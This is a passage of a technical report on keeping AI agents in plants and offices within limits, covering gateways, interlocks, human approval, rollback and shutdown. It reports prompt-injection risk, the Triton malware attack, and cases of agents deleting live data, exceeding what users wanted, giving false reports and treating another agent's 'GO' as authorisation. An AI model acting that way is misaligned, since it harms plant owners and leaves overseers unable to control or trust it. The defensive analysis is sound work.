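| *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, planning | Random state machines with 4 to 25 states | Other models | GPT-4o found a valid route every time; a small Llama model managed 30% on the largest machines | None |
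| *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, heating | Two small laboratory heaters | PID | Average error of 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5, 0.76 with PID | None |
| Vyas, Gill and colleagues | Simulated mixer and reactor | Two GPT models compared | Valid recovery decisions within the time each process allows | None reported |
| Nogueira and Skogestad | Barn ventilation over four days | Rule-based against model-based coordinator | A logged reason for the agents' decisions at five-minute intervals | None reported |
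| Schall | Five synthetic scenarios | Versions with fewer components | Unsafe proposals in 10% to 70% of runs; the code caught all those in the categories it covers | 43 proposals written in advance |
| Gopali and colleagues | Recorded data from a water-treatment testbed | Two older forecasting models | Breaches prevented in 5 of 15 trials, against 4 and 2 | Artificial disturbances only |
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column | PID and MPC | Without the gate, about a third of MPC's error when moving to a target, but ten times its error when correcting disturbances | None |
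| Vyas and Mercangöz | Simulated reactor and distillation column | No agent: 18 stops in 20 scenarios | 5 to 15 stops, depending on the model and the check | Forbidden proposals written in advance; rules blocked them in 12 of 20 cases |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The random state machines had no physical process attached, and a standard search algorithm solves such puzzles reliably. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* calls its heating results similar to PID, but GPT-3.5's error in simulation was about three times PID's.

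In Gopali and colleagues' comparison, a trial counted as a breach if the forecasting model being tested predicted one. The new system predicted eight breaches and prevented five, while one of the older models predicted four and prevented all four. The outcomes are also forecasts, since the experiment did not drain a real tank.

Rosenthal's results are more useful to a plant owner because the baselines are strong. The results suggest leaving routine corrections to a conventional controller and using the agent, if at all, when the plant needs new targets.

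None of these papers reports testing its design against an attacker who could adapt to the design's checks. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) calls prompt injection a credible threat once a model reads text from the plant, and says the model should never have authority to execute commands. Gopali and colleagues leave attacks on the forecasting model itself to future work.

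### Which check prevented the most shutdowns?

Of these studies, only *OperAItor* compares several kinds of check on the same plant with several models. It covers 20 scenarios with failed pumps, leaks, faulty sensors and similar problems. The code rejected malformed commands and setpoints outside the permitted range even with no further check. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a plant stop.

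| Model | No further check | Second language model | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

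The written rules require the agent to cite plant data from a trusted record, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure. The model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. These rules helped the weakest model most, possibly because filling in the required record guided it towards a usable command. No check was best for every model, and the second language model worsened results in two of the five rows.

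Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The simulation check had an unrealistic advantage because it used a perfect copy of the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped write a published standard for the kind of rules they tested.

The researchers also paused the plant while the agent was deciding. With Mistral 7B, a decision took 405 seconds on average, including the simulation check. The fastest fault stopped the plant 414 seconds after the fault began, and the monitoring system needed part of that time to detect it, so a real plant might have stopped before the agent reached a decision.

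### False readings

Every rule so far assumes the level or pressure reading is correct. Suppose the tank's sensor reports 3.65 m when the true level is 3.8 m. The gateway then calculates a bound of 0.058 m³/s and permits the dangerous request for 0.05 m³/s.

If engineers know the largest likely error e, they can build it into the rule:

q ≤ A(H − h − e)/T.

If the sensor can be off by up to 0.05 m, the bound at a reading of 3.8 m falls from 0.033 to 0.025 m³/s. The tank fills more slowly, but the gateway no longer depends on an exact reading. This margin doesn't protect against a sensor that sticks or an attacker who can send any reading.

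A safety function with its own sensor can help in those cases. One *OperAItor* fault makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. If the ordinary controller holds the reading at its usual 3.0 bar, the true pressure is 4.2 bar. The first safety function uses the true pressure, so it acts when that reaches 4.0 bar. In the simulation it always receives the true pressure, but in a real plant its sensor can fail too. A float switch is useful partly because it works differently from an electronic level sensor, so the same fault is less likely to affect both.

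### Wrong limits

A limit can be correct for normal operation but wrong during a fault. In one *OperAItor* scenario, a drum that collects liquid was leaking. The agent lowered the drum's target level to a value within the permitted range, so the plant drew off more liquid. The safety system stopped the plant after about 23 minutes. Without an agent, the plant would have run for about 46 minutes.

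Gopali and colleagues' published algorithm caps the rate and duration of draining but sets no minimum tank level. The largest plan it allows removes 60 mm per time step for 50 steps, a total of 3,000 mm, from a tank that reaches its critical level at 1,000 mm. Because the algorithm selects for the lowest peak, it also tends to drain too much rather than too little.

Limits that are too tight cause a different problem. The gate blocks requests even when the process is running well, and operators who face this every day will be tempted to switch it off. Rosenthal set the column's purity target at 99%, which was also one of the nine limits. The ordinary controller often settled very slightly above 99%, and the gate treated this as a violation. In a set of 250 runs, this overlap caused 534 of the 590 blocked requests. Under one set of operating conditions, the gate blocked the first request in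 all 50 runs, although the column was running well.

Somebody also has to collect the limits and keep them current. The tutorial on fault-tolerant control says that the largest cost of deployment is assembling a plant's diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits, and that people still have to review whatever software extracts from safety-critical documents. It treats this mostly as a one-time cost, but limits can change. A main that could take 6 bar when new may take only 5 after thirty years of corrosion, so the company should update the limits in the gateway whenever it inspects or replaces a pipe.

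### Safe commands that combine badly

Two commands can each pass a check but together break the limit. Suppose the tank level is 3.8 m and outflow equals the existing inflow. One agent asks pump 1 to add 0.03 m³/s, and another asks the same of pump 2. Each request is below the bound of 0.033 m³/s, but together they add 0.06 m³/s, which could raise the level to 4.16 m. The gateway has to check the total, including commands it has accepted but the pumps haven't yet carried out.

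A series of commands from one agent can also go wrong slowly. In six of ten runs under one set of conditions, Rosenthal's ungated agent abandoned the specified purity and kept resetting its target to the column's drifting state. The gate let the early requests through because each was safe over the next 30 minutes, and it intervened only when the drift approached a limit. It reduced the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8.

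When the gate rejected a target, it kept the last one it had accepted, which had drifted along with the agent. In one case, the gate even blocked the agent's later attempt to return to the specified purity, because the sudden change would have required a negative flow. Rosenthal places the gate in the Simplex tradition, but this fallback falls short of a simple, independently verified controller. Adding one line to the prompt eliminated the drift in all ten runs, so work on the model can still prevent problems that a gate only contains.

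The water company could measure every change from the last pressure an operator approved instead of the last one the agent requested. If the operator approved 4.6 bar and the total allowance is 0.3 bar, ten small requests can't take the main beyond 4.9 bar.

### When the agent changes the controller's program

An agent that can load a new program onto a PLC can remove the third layer and often the fourth. It may do so by accident. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up the program for pump 1, and the result contains these lines:

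```
IF mode = AUTO THEN
    IF level > 4.0 THEN pump := OFF; END_IF;
END_IF;
```

The old version stopped the pump above 4.0 m in every mode, while the new one does so only in automatic mode. The new version compiles and passes a test in automatic mode, but if an operator later switches to manual during maintenance, the interlock will not stop the pump.

A model checker, the kind of tool that CaMeLoT uses on an agent's plans, could find the mistake. Given the property "whenever the level is above 4.0 m, the pump is off", it would return a counterexample in which the pump is running in manual mode at a level of 4.1 m. The engineer still has to state the right property. If the property covers only automatic mode, the faulty program will pass the check.

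*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* describes one system that uses such feedback. LLM4PLC (Fakih and colleagues, 2024) generates PLC programs from plain language and returns a verifier's findings to the model for correction. Kersting and Benndorf's demonstration assistant compiles its code before loading it, which catches programming-language errors but not a missing interlock. There is little evidence yet on how often AI-written control code passes such checks and still behaves dangerously in a plant.

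The water company can let the agent draft program changes but not load them. An engineer compares the draft line by line with the running program, runs the model checker, and then tests the draft on a spare PLC connected to a simulated tank, including in manual mode and with a failed sensor. After someone has loaded the approved program from a separate computer, software can regularly compare a fingerprint of the running program with that of the approved version.

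### Triton and the separate safety path

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the engineering workstation for its safety controllers. These controllers, Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the process down if it became dangerous. From the workstation, the attackers loaded malware, later called Triton, that could read and change the controllers' programs.

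In August, some of the controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led investigators to the malware. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, disclosed it that December. Nobody was hurt. If the malware had worked as intended, the attackers could have disabled the plant's protection without the operators noticing and then pushed the process past its limits.

The safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but somebody had left it set to allow them. Although the safety system was separate equipment, the attackers could also reach its workstation through the plant's network, which it shared with the systems it was supposed to protect against.

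Suppose the gateway misses one dangerous command in 100, and the float switch fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail on about one dangerous command in 10,000. But the second layer adds almost no protection if one stolen password lets an attacker change the gateway's limit and disable the switch. An agent that can write to both the process and its protection creates the same risk.

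In *OperAItor*, the agent can't change a safety threshold because the simulator has no command for it. A real plant has to create that restriction with wiring, network boundaries and locked switches. The restriction also follows the agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions. The agent may see that a safety function has tripped, but it should have no way to reset or reprogram that function, even with an operator's signed approval for an ordinary setpoint change.

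The water company wires its float switch directly to the pumps' power supply. A second contact signals the control room when the switch trips, but nothing can send the switch a command. To change the trip level, a technician has to climb the tank and move the switch. Technicians already have to climb it now and then to lift the float by hand and check that the pumps stop.

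## What can human approval catch, and what does it miss?

People can catch errors that break no rule. The mistaken request for 5.4 bar at pump 4 may pass every check in ordinary code, but a planner who asked for less pressure and sees "up 0.4 bar" on the screen can tell it is wrong. Whether people catch such errors depends on what the screen shows them and how many requests they have already approved that day.

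### Before, during and after

An approver decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect, a supervisor watches it happen and can stop it, and a reviewer checks finished actions later, often only a sample of them.

Whether a person should approve an action beforehand, supervise it or review it afterward depends on how quickly it happens and whether it can be undone. If pump 4 can change the pressure by only 0.1 bar a minute, a move from 5.0 to 4.6 bar takes four minutes, and a supervisor who sees the pressure rising instead can stop it early. A payment happens in one step, so a supervisor has no time to stop it. Review is enough for a wrong delivery date, which someone can correct the next morning, but it comes too late to prevent a burst main.

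### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the agent writes, "I'd like to adjust pump 4 to reduce strain on the bearing. Is that OK?" The planner can only judge whether this sounds sensible. The policy gateway could show the call itself:

```
Pump 4, pressure target
Now:        5.0 bar   (sensor history, 40 seconds old)
Requested:  5.4 bar
Change:     UP 0.4 bar
```

The gateway calculates the last line from the plant's own reading, so the model's mistake about the direction cannot carry over to the screen.

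It may help to leave the agent's explanation out of the approval request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text, which might lead it to a bad decision. In a test, the reviewer performed worse when it also received that text and the tools' results. People may not have the same weakness, but leaving out the explanation takes little effort.

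The approver also needs the right knowledge. The planner knows what the request was supposed to do, while the control-room operator knows the state of the plant, such as whether a crew needs full pressure tonight to flush a pipe. The water company therefore asks the planner to confirm the form before it leaves the office and the operator to confirm it before the gateway writes the value.

### Tying the approval to the command

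An approval gives little protection if the command can change afterwards, or if something other than a person can give it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation. The pump gateway can prevent both with a digital signature:

1. The gateway writes the request in a fixed form: pump 4, 4.6 bar, request 3107, valid until 14:10.
2. It calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes.
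3. The operator confirms with a smart card, which signs the fingerprint. The agent has no access to the card.
4. Just before writing, the gateway calculates the fingerprint again from the command it is about to send. It checks the signature and the time, and that request 3107 has not already run.

If someone changes 4.6 to 5.4 after the approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the gateway rejects the request. The request number stops an attacker from reusing an approval, and the time limit keeps an afternoon approval from taking effect at night, when the town uses less water.

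The operator's signature protects a command only as far as the gateway, because basic Modbus has no field for a signature. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems*, a draft specification, proposes signed messages for Modbus and other industrial protocols, but old controllers would still need something in front of them to check the signatures. The operator's screen must also get its text from the gateway. If an intruder controls the screen, the operator may read one command and sign another.

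### Osprey at the Advanced Light Source

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for agents that work on particle accelerators and similar equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses it in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, which supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Analyses that only read data run in a read-only mode. Anything that writes to the machine needs an operator's approval, and the code runs in an isolated container. The agent can also present its whole plan first, so the operator can edit or reject individual steps.

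In an example from Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, an operator asks the agent to increase the current in a steering magnet by 0.5 A. The agent finds the magnet's address, reads a current of 1.2 A and proposes 1.7 A. Ordinary code checks that writing to the control system is switched on and that the value is within limits. The operator then sees a prompt with the exact address and "1.7 A". If the operator approves, the software releases the same call it had paused, so the agent cannot substitute another.

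However, the prompt in this example leaves out the present value. If the agent had subtracted 0.5 A by mistake, the prompt would have shown "0.7 A", and the operator would have had to remember that the present value was 1.2 A to notice the error.

Approving a script is harder than approving one value. In a test on the running accelerator, the agent received a single request to move magnet arrays called insertion devices through their range and back while measuring the beam. The request specified 30 points, with a five-second wait and five measurements at each, taken at five per second. If the script visits 30 points in each direction, one approval covers 60 movements and about six minutes of operation per device. The operator has to judge the code beforehand and supervise the machine during the run.

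Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, report that their agent cut preparation time by two orders of magnitude, even compared with an expert writing the script, and stayed within the operators' safety constraints. The person approving the script should spend some of the saved time reading it.

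*Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey by May 2026. The newer version screens code for risky patterns before a person sees it. Neither the 2025 paper nor the status report gives the rate at which operators rejected or corrected writes. Osprey shows that approval is workable on real machines, but not how many errors it catches.

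Some of its settings can also weaken approval. For each tool, a facility chooses "always", "selective" or "skip", and "selective" lets Claude decide whether to request approval. If an attacker has deceived Claude, it may not do so. Operators can also change the approval setting during a session by typing a short command. The water company should set pump commands to "always" in a file that neither the agent nor the operator on shift can edit.

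### Approved commands over OPC UA

In a 2026 paper, Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski combine a language-model agent with OPC UA and a cryptographic approval gate. The agent acts through OPC UA methods, predefined functions that a machine offers to other software, and the PLC keeps these actions within its safety limits. The gate blocks every physical action that lacks documented human authorisation. The agent also looks up technical data in standardised machine descriptions, which makes it less likely to invent a value.

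They tried the design on two tasks in a laboratory:

| Task | Processing alone | Including approval | Experts' estimate for doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 1.7 seconds | 14.9 seconds | About 8 minutes |
| Scheduling | About 15 seconds | 62 seconds | 25 to 40 minutes |

Approval added about 13 seconds to one task and 47 to the other, and both still took far less time than the estimates for manual work. Each figure comes from a single scripted run with one person's response, so neither can be taken as typical. The times don't show whether the approver would have noticed a wrong command.

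### How carefully do people look?

The best data on human approval come from programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default for approval before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated reviewer would review commands instead by default on several plans, and reported that users had been approving 97% of the prompts. An earlier Anthropic post gave a figure of 93%.

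A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more critically than commands. However, they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

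Human review would have added almost nothing to automated review. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells this product, so it had a reason to show that its reviewer works better than people. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and an operator who has to answer for a burst main may check more carefully. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with plant operators approving an agent's commands.

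The automated reviewer did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A planner has the advantage of knowing what the request meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

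Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Control rooms had similar problems long before language models. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and deprives them of the practice they need to take over. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people monitor automation during a simulated flight task. Participants who had other work to do missed most of the automation's failures if it was consistently reliable, but caught most of them if its reliability varied. An agent that is nearly always right may therefore get less scrutiny than one that often errs.

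Too many warnings cause a different problem, because nobody can investigate them all. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Approval prompts can pile up in the same way.

### What 500 approvals a day cost

Suppose the water company's agents make 500 tool calls a day and a person spends 20 seconds approving each one. The approvals take about 2.8 hours, more than a third of an eight-hour shift. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* warns that requiring approval for every call can "transfer the risk from an automated decision to an overloaded employee".

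The company can reduce the number by asking of each kind of action whether someone can undo it and how much harm it could do first. The rules in the policy gateway then apply the answers:

| Tool call | Calls a day | If the call is wrong | Oversight | Approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records or sensor history | 400 | No record changes | None | 0 |
| Change a delivery or inspection date | 60 | Someone can correct it | Review of a sample the next day | 0 |
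| Close a work order | 20 | Easy to reopen, but a missing repair may go unnoticed | Approval | 20 |
| Raise a purchase order | 12 | The supplier may refuse to cancel | Approval | 12 |
| Edit a supplier's record | 4 | A payment may go to a thief | Approval | 4 |
| Request a pump setpoint | 4 | A main may burst | Approval by planner and operator | 8 |
| **Total** | **500** | | | **44** |

At 20 seconds each, 44 approvals take about 15 minutes. If the company gave people two minutes to think about each one, the total would still be only 88 minutes.

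Human approval doesn't remove the need for other safeguards. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

Sorting is also harder in a large facility. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes Osprey at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, where one control system has a few million channels and no natural boundaries for dividing up the approval policy. A facility like that could start with every channel closed to the agent and open a few at a time.

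### Should every command to a plant need approval?

The agencies' call for a human in the loop is easiest to defend where commands are few and mistakes are hard to undo. The water company's agent requests only four pump changes a day, so approval adds little work and gives two people the chance to catch a wrong value that is within the limits.

Some processes move too fast to wait for human approval. In the tank example, the gateway allowed up to 300 seconds for stopping the flow. If closing the valve also needed an approval that took 47 seconds, the reaction time would grow to 347 seconds, and the permitted inflow would fall from 0.033 to 0.029 m³/s. If the operator were away from the desk, the tank could overflow. Verified protective actions, such as closing that valve, should therefore run without approval. An agent's request should expire if nobody answers, leaving the pump at its last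 approved target.

This exception applies to the simple controller and the interlocks. It does not justify letting the agent act without approval in emergencies, because the *OperAItor* tests showed that the agent may be too slow as well.

The other objection, that approval becomes a formality, is stronger. If operators approve dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, a company that relies on approval alone has very little protection. The pressure limit has to apply even after an operator approves a pump command, so that a mistaken approval can't burst a main.

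The company can also measure how well its approvers catch errors. Once a week, the gateway could show an operator a test request that it will never carry out, such as a pressure change at a pump that a crew has shut down for repair. If operators approve 10 of 50 test requests in a year, they miss roughly one in five obvious errors. Sending them fewer requests will probably help more than telling them to be more careful.

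## How are wrong actions contained, noticed and undone?

Some wrong actions will get past both the rules and the approvers. Suppose a planner asks the water company's agent to move the inspections in the East district back by a week. The agent omits the district limit and starts moving inspections all over town. It has permission for every edit, and changing a date needs no approval. The damage depends on how fast the agent works, how soon somebody notices and whether the company can restore the old dates.

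### A limit on the damage

If the agent makes r changes a minute and somebody stops it after t minutes, then

wrong records ≤ r × t.

If an agent makes 20 changes a minute for 15 minutes, up to 300 records may be wrong. A cap of two changes a minute reduces that to 30. The cap also slows down correct work, so moving the 38 inspections that the planner meant to move would take 19 minutes instead of two.

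The 15 minutes have to cover noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. If the agent starts at 5 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., 900 minutes pass, and even with the first cap, the agent can change 1,800 records. The company therefore adds a second cap of 100 date changes in any 24 hours, well above the usual 60 a day. The daily limit on purchase orders similarly restricts how much money the agent can commit before someone notices.

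Ordinary code has to enforce these caps. It should count changed records instead of tool calls, because one bulk update call can change thousands of records. It should also add up the changes from all agents, because ten copies of an agent, each capped at two changes a minute, can make 20 changes a minute between them.

### Trying a change where it can do no harm

A test environment is a copy of a system where mistakes affect nothing outside the copy. The water company's copy has its own credentials, fictional suppliers and a mail server that delivers nothing. Replit's agent lacked this separation when it deleted live data.

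If an agent writes and runs its own programs, the company can confine them to a sandbox. In their October 2026 practices for handling agent incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Software builds a fresh sandbox for each job and destroys it afterwards, so a program that an attacker or the agent left behind does not survive into the next job. Destroying the sandbox also destroys evidence, unless the company copies the logs out first.

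The agencies also recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The writing agent needs to reach only a few systems, such as purchasing and the model provider. Each permitted destination still needs checking, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Outbound limits also don't stop the agent from changing the inspection dates, because it changes them in a system it is allowed to reach.

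A preview would help there. Before a bulk change, the maintenance system can work out which records the request would affect:

```
Task:          reschedule inspections, East district
Would change:  412 work orders
               38 in East district
               374 in other districts
```

The planner can see the mistake without checking 412 dates. Ordinary code can also reject the request, because the task was for one district and the change covers several.

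The company can also make large changes in stages. The agent moves five inspections and waits for the planner to look at them before it moves the rest. This limits the damage to five records if the planner notices the error, but the error may not show in such a small batch. If all five are in the East district, they will look correct, so the code should pick them at random from all 412. Only about one in eleven of the 412 are in the East district.

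### Deletion and backups

When the agent deletes a record, the system can hide it for 30 days before a separate program erases it, using a credential the agent doesn't have. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice that the record is gone. Thirty days is enough for an open work order but may be too short for a contract that people read once a year.

Backups need similar separation. The water company's backup server logs in to the purchasing system with a read-only account and collects a copy every night. The agent's credential does not work on the backup server, and the storage blocks deletion of any copy less than 30 days old, even by an administrator.

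A backup is a poor way to fix a few hundred records. If the last copy is from 2 a.m. and the agent makes its mistake at 10 a.m., restoring the whole database also erases every change employees have made since 2 a.m. For smaller repairs, the system needs a history of each record's old and new values.

### Rollback and compensation

A true rollback restores the earlier state as if the action had never happened. It works only until someone or something outside the system acts on the change. After that, the company needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund after a payment. The refund can arrive late or incomplete, and both transactions stay on record.

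| Wrong action | Rollback is possible | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Move an inspection | Until a crew misses it | Book another inspection |
| Raise a purchase order | Until it goes to the supplier | Ask the supplier to cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Release a payment | While it waits in the company's own queue | Ask the bank and the recipient to return the money |
| Send an email | During a delay before sending | Send a correction |
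| Leak contract prices | Never | Warn the suppliers concerned |
| Raise the pressure until a main bursts | Never | Repair the main |

The company can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each purchase order for 30 minutes before sending it, an employee who notices a mistake in that time can delete the order without involving the supplier.

In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long job into steps and writing a compensating action for each one in advance. They called such a job a saga. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. An agent's job can work the same way if someone writes the compensating actions beforehand, so that the agent doesn't make them up after it has gone wrong. These actions also have to pass through the policy gateway, because they can be wrong too, for example by refunding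 the wrong account.

Even a simple rollback can overwrite good work. Suppose the agent has changed 300 dates by the time somebody stops it, and the company starts repairs the next morning. For each record outside the East district, ordinary code checks whether the date is still the one the agent wrote:

| Records | What the code finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | In the East district, so the change was correct | Nothing |
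| 247 | Still the agent's date | The code restores the old date |
| 20 | Somebody has changed the date since | A planner decides |
| 5 | Still the agent's date, but the old date has passed | A planner books a new inspection |

### SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, combine rollback with a gradual loss of permissions. Their system sits in the software around the model and works like this:

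1. After every three steps, it saves a snapshot of the agent's files and stored memory.
2. Fixed rules give each proposed tool call a risk score. Low-risk calls go ahead and high-risk calls fail. For the ones in between, a second language model judges whether the call is safe.
3. If the second model is unsure, it has to decide whether the call came from the user's wishes or from an injected instruction.
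4. If it diagnoses an injection, the system blocks the call, restores the latest snapshot and lowers the agent's permissions by one level. The first level removes destructive tools, the second network tools and the third tools that run programs. At the fourth, the agent can only read.
5. After five safe actions in a row, the agent gets one level back.

Each tool comes with a token that expires after ten minutes or 50 uses, which also limits the damage. Restoring the agent's memory from a snapshot can remove a hostile note that the agent saved later.

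The researchers tested the system on 200 tasks, with and without five types of attack. These results are for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in its faster mode, without extended reasoning. The middle figure in each cell is for an agent protected only by a safety policy in its prompt.

| Type of agent | Successful attacks: no protection / prompt / SafeHarness | Tasks with a meaningful response: no protection / prompt / SafeHarness |
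|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% / 38.7% / 26.4% | 95.3% / 94.7% / 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% / 29.2% / 20.2% | 86.5% / 91.8% / 77.9% |
| Agent that learns skills | 60.9% / 53.0% / 38.0% | 95.3% / 95.3% / 95.1% |

SafeHarness did best against attacks in every row of the table, but at least a fifth of attacks still succeeded. For the single agent, a few lines in the prompt achieved almost half of the improvement. The tools were simulated, and a language model graded the results. The main results also cover the whole system, so they don't show how much rollback contributed. The system blocked 1,152 of the single agent's actions, so those actions needed no rollback.

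The design has two weaknesses that matter for the water company. First, the latest snapshot may already contain the damage. For example, the agent might make a harmful change at step 4, before the system takes a snapshot at step 6 and the second model diagnoses the injection at step 7. Rolling back to that snapshot would keep the change. Second, the agent automatically regains its permissions after five harmless actions, so an attacker may only have to wait. A company can keep older snapshots and have an employee restore the permissions, but neither measure would bring back an email the agent has already sent.

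### What to record, and where

To repair the dates, the company needs a record of each change. An entry in the maintenance system could look like this:

```
10:42:07   work order 2291, West district
           inspection date: 14 Dec -> 21 Dec
           writing agent, for planner Ruiz
           task: reschedule East district    request 5120
```

The entry keeps the old value so that the change can be rolled back. It also shows the mistake, because the work order is in the West district and the task was for the East. Under the same request number, the policy gateway stores the text that the model received, any approval and any calls it refused, so an investigator could trace a change of bank details to the thief's email. The stored text may include private information, so National Law Review advises companies to reconcile such records with their privacy and retention rules before an incident.

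The system that receives a change should keep the main record of it, because the agent's own account is unreliable, as the false reports at the Korean drying plant showed. Anyone who takes over the agent's computer may also be able to edit the logs on it. CISA's guidance on logging, published in August 2026, treats AI output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA also warns that an intruder who compromises the logging system can prevent detection and corrupt evidence. The water company's systems therefore send a copy of each entry to a separate store that accepts new entries but no edits.

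Comparing two independent records can also reveal changes that bypassed the gateway. If the gateway forwarded 41 changes yesterday but the purchasing system recorded 44 under the gateway's credential, three went around the gateway, possibly because somebody stole the credential.

The comparison works only if the clocks agree. If the gateway's clock is three minutes fast, the logs can show a change in the purchasing system before the gateway approved it. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that US agencies must synchronise their timestamps and keep logs searchable for six months. Under CISA's baseline, logs should also remain retrievable for a year. The government dropped an earlier, broader requirement because most agencies found it too expensive to store large amounts of data with no clear use. A company with a small budget could start by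 logging the changes its agents make and the calls its gateway refuses.

Records also help a company notice a problem while it is happening. The October practices suggest canaries, which are traps that reveal when an agent has gone outside its intended limits. The water company could create a record for a fake supplier that no task needs. Any edit to that record would raise an alarm, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it.

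### Stopping an agent

Ending the agent's process is the obvious way to stop it, but a scheduler may restart the process a minute later. Another copy may be running elsewhere, and the agent may have left requests in a queue. If an attacker has copied its credential, the attacker does not need the process at all. The water company would stop its writing agent in this order:

1. An employee sets the policy gateway to refuse all of the agent's changes. This takes effect at the next call.
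2. The authorisation server revokes the agent's tokens, including any refresh tokens. IT staff replace any fixed keys that the agent could use.
3. They save the agent's memory and logs, then end the process and switch off its schedule.
4. They cancel its waiting purchase orders and pump requests.
5. They check whether other agents with the same tools or instructions have made the same mistake.

Revocation may take a few minutes to take effect. If a system accepts a five-minute token without checking whether it has been revoked, an agent limited to two changes a minute can alter up to ten more records. The gateway blocks the agent's calls during that time, but it can't block calls that bypass it.

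A company can't revoke a key it has forgotten about. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises companies to prepare in advance by listing an AI system's keys, accounts and delegated tokens, deciding what they can isolate without breaking production, and assessing the consequences of doing nothing.

Any planner or operator should be able to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop only inconveniences the office for an hour or two. Ordinary code should also be able to stop it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The gateway could, for example, stop the agent after three refused calls in five minutes or whenever logging fails.

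Restarting the agent should take more care. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should first check that monitoring, logging, network limits and the shutdown mechanism work. They can also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. At the water company, operators would resend the faulty East district request in the test environment.

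### When the agent stops and the pump keeps running

In a plant, stopping the agent doesn't make the process safe. Suppose an operator misses the wrong sign and approves 5.4 bar at pump 4. If the company then shuts the agent down, the PLC will keep holding 5.4 bar until someone or something lowers the pressure.

Control therefore has to pass to conventional automation or to a person, and engineers have to decide in advance what happens then. The pump gateway stores a standing pressure for each pump, which engineers chose and the agent cannot change. When somebody stops the agent, the gateway returns each pump the agent adjusted to its standing pressure at the permitted rate and alerts the operator. Returning to the last approved target would not correct the mistake, because the operator had approved the wrong pressure, 5.4 bar. At the storage tank, the simple controller takes over instead.

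This works as long as the company can trust its controllers. If an attacker may have changed their programs, or if the SCADA software is down, people have to run the pumps by hand. Few organisations can do this for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, quotes this figure from a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The survey recorded what respondents believed, and some of the other 85% may be able to keep part of their operations going.

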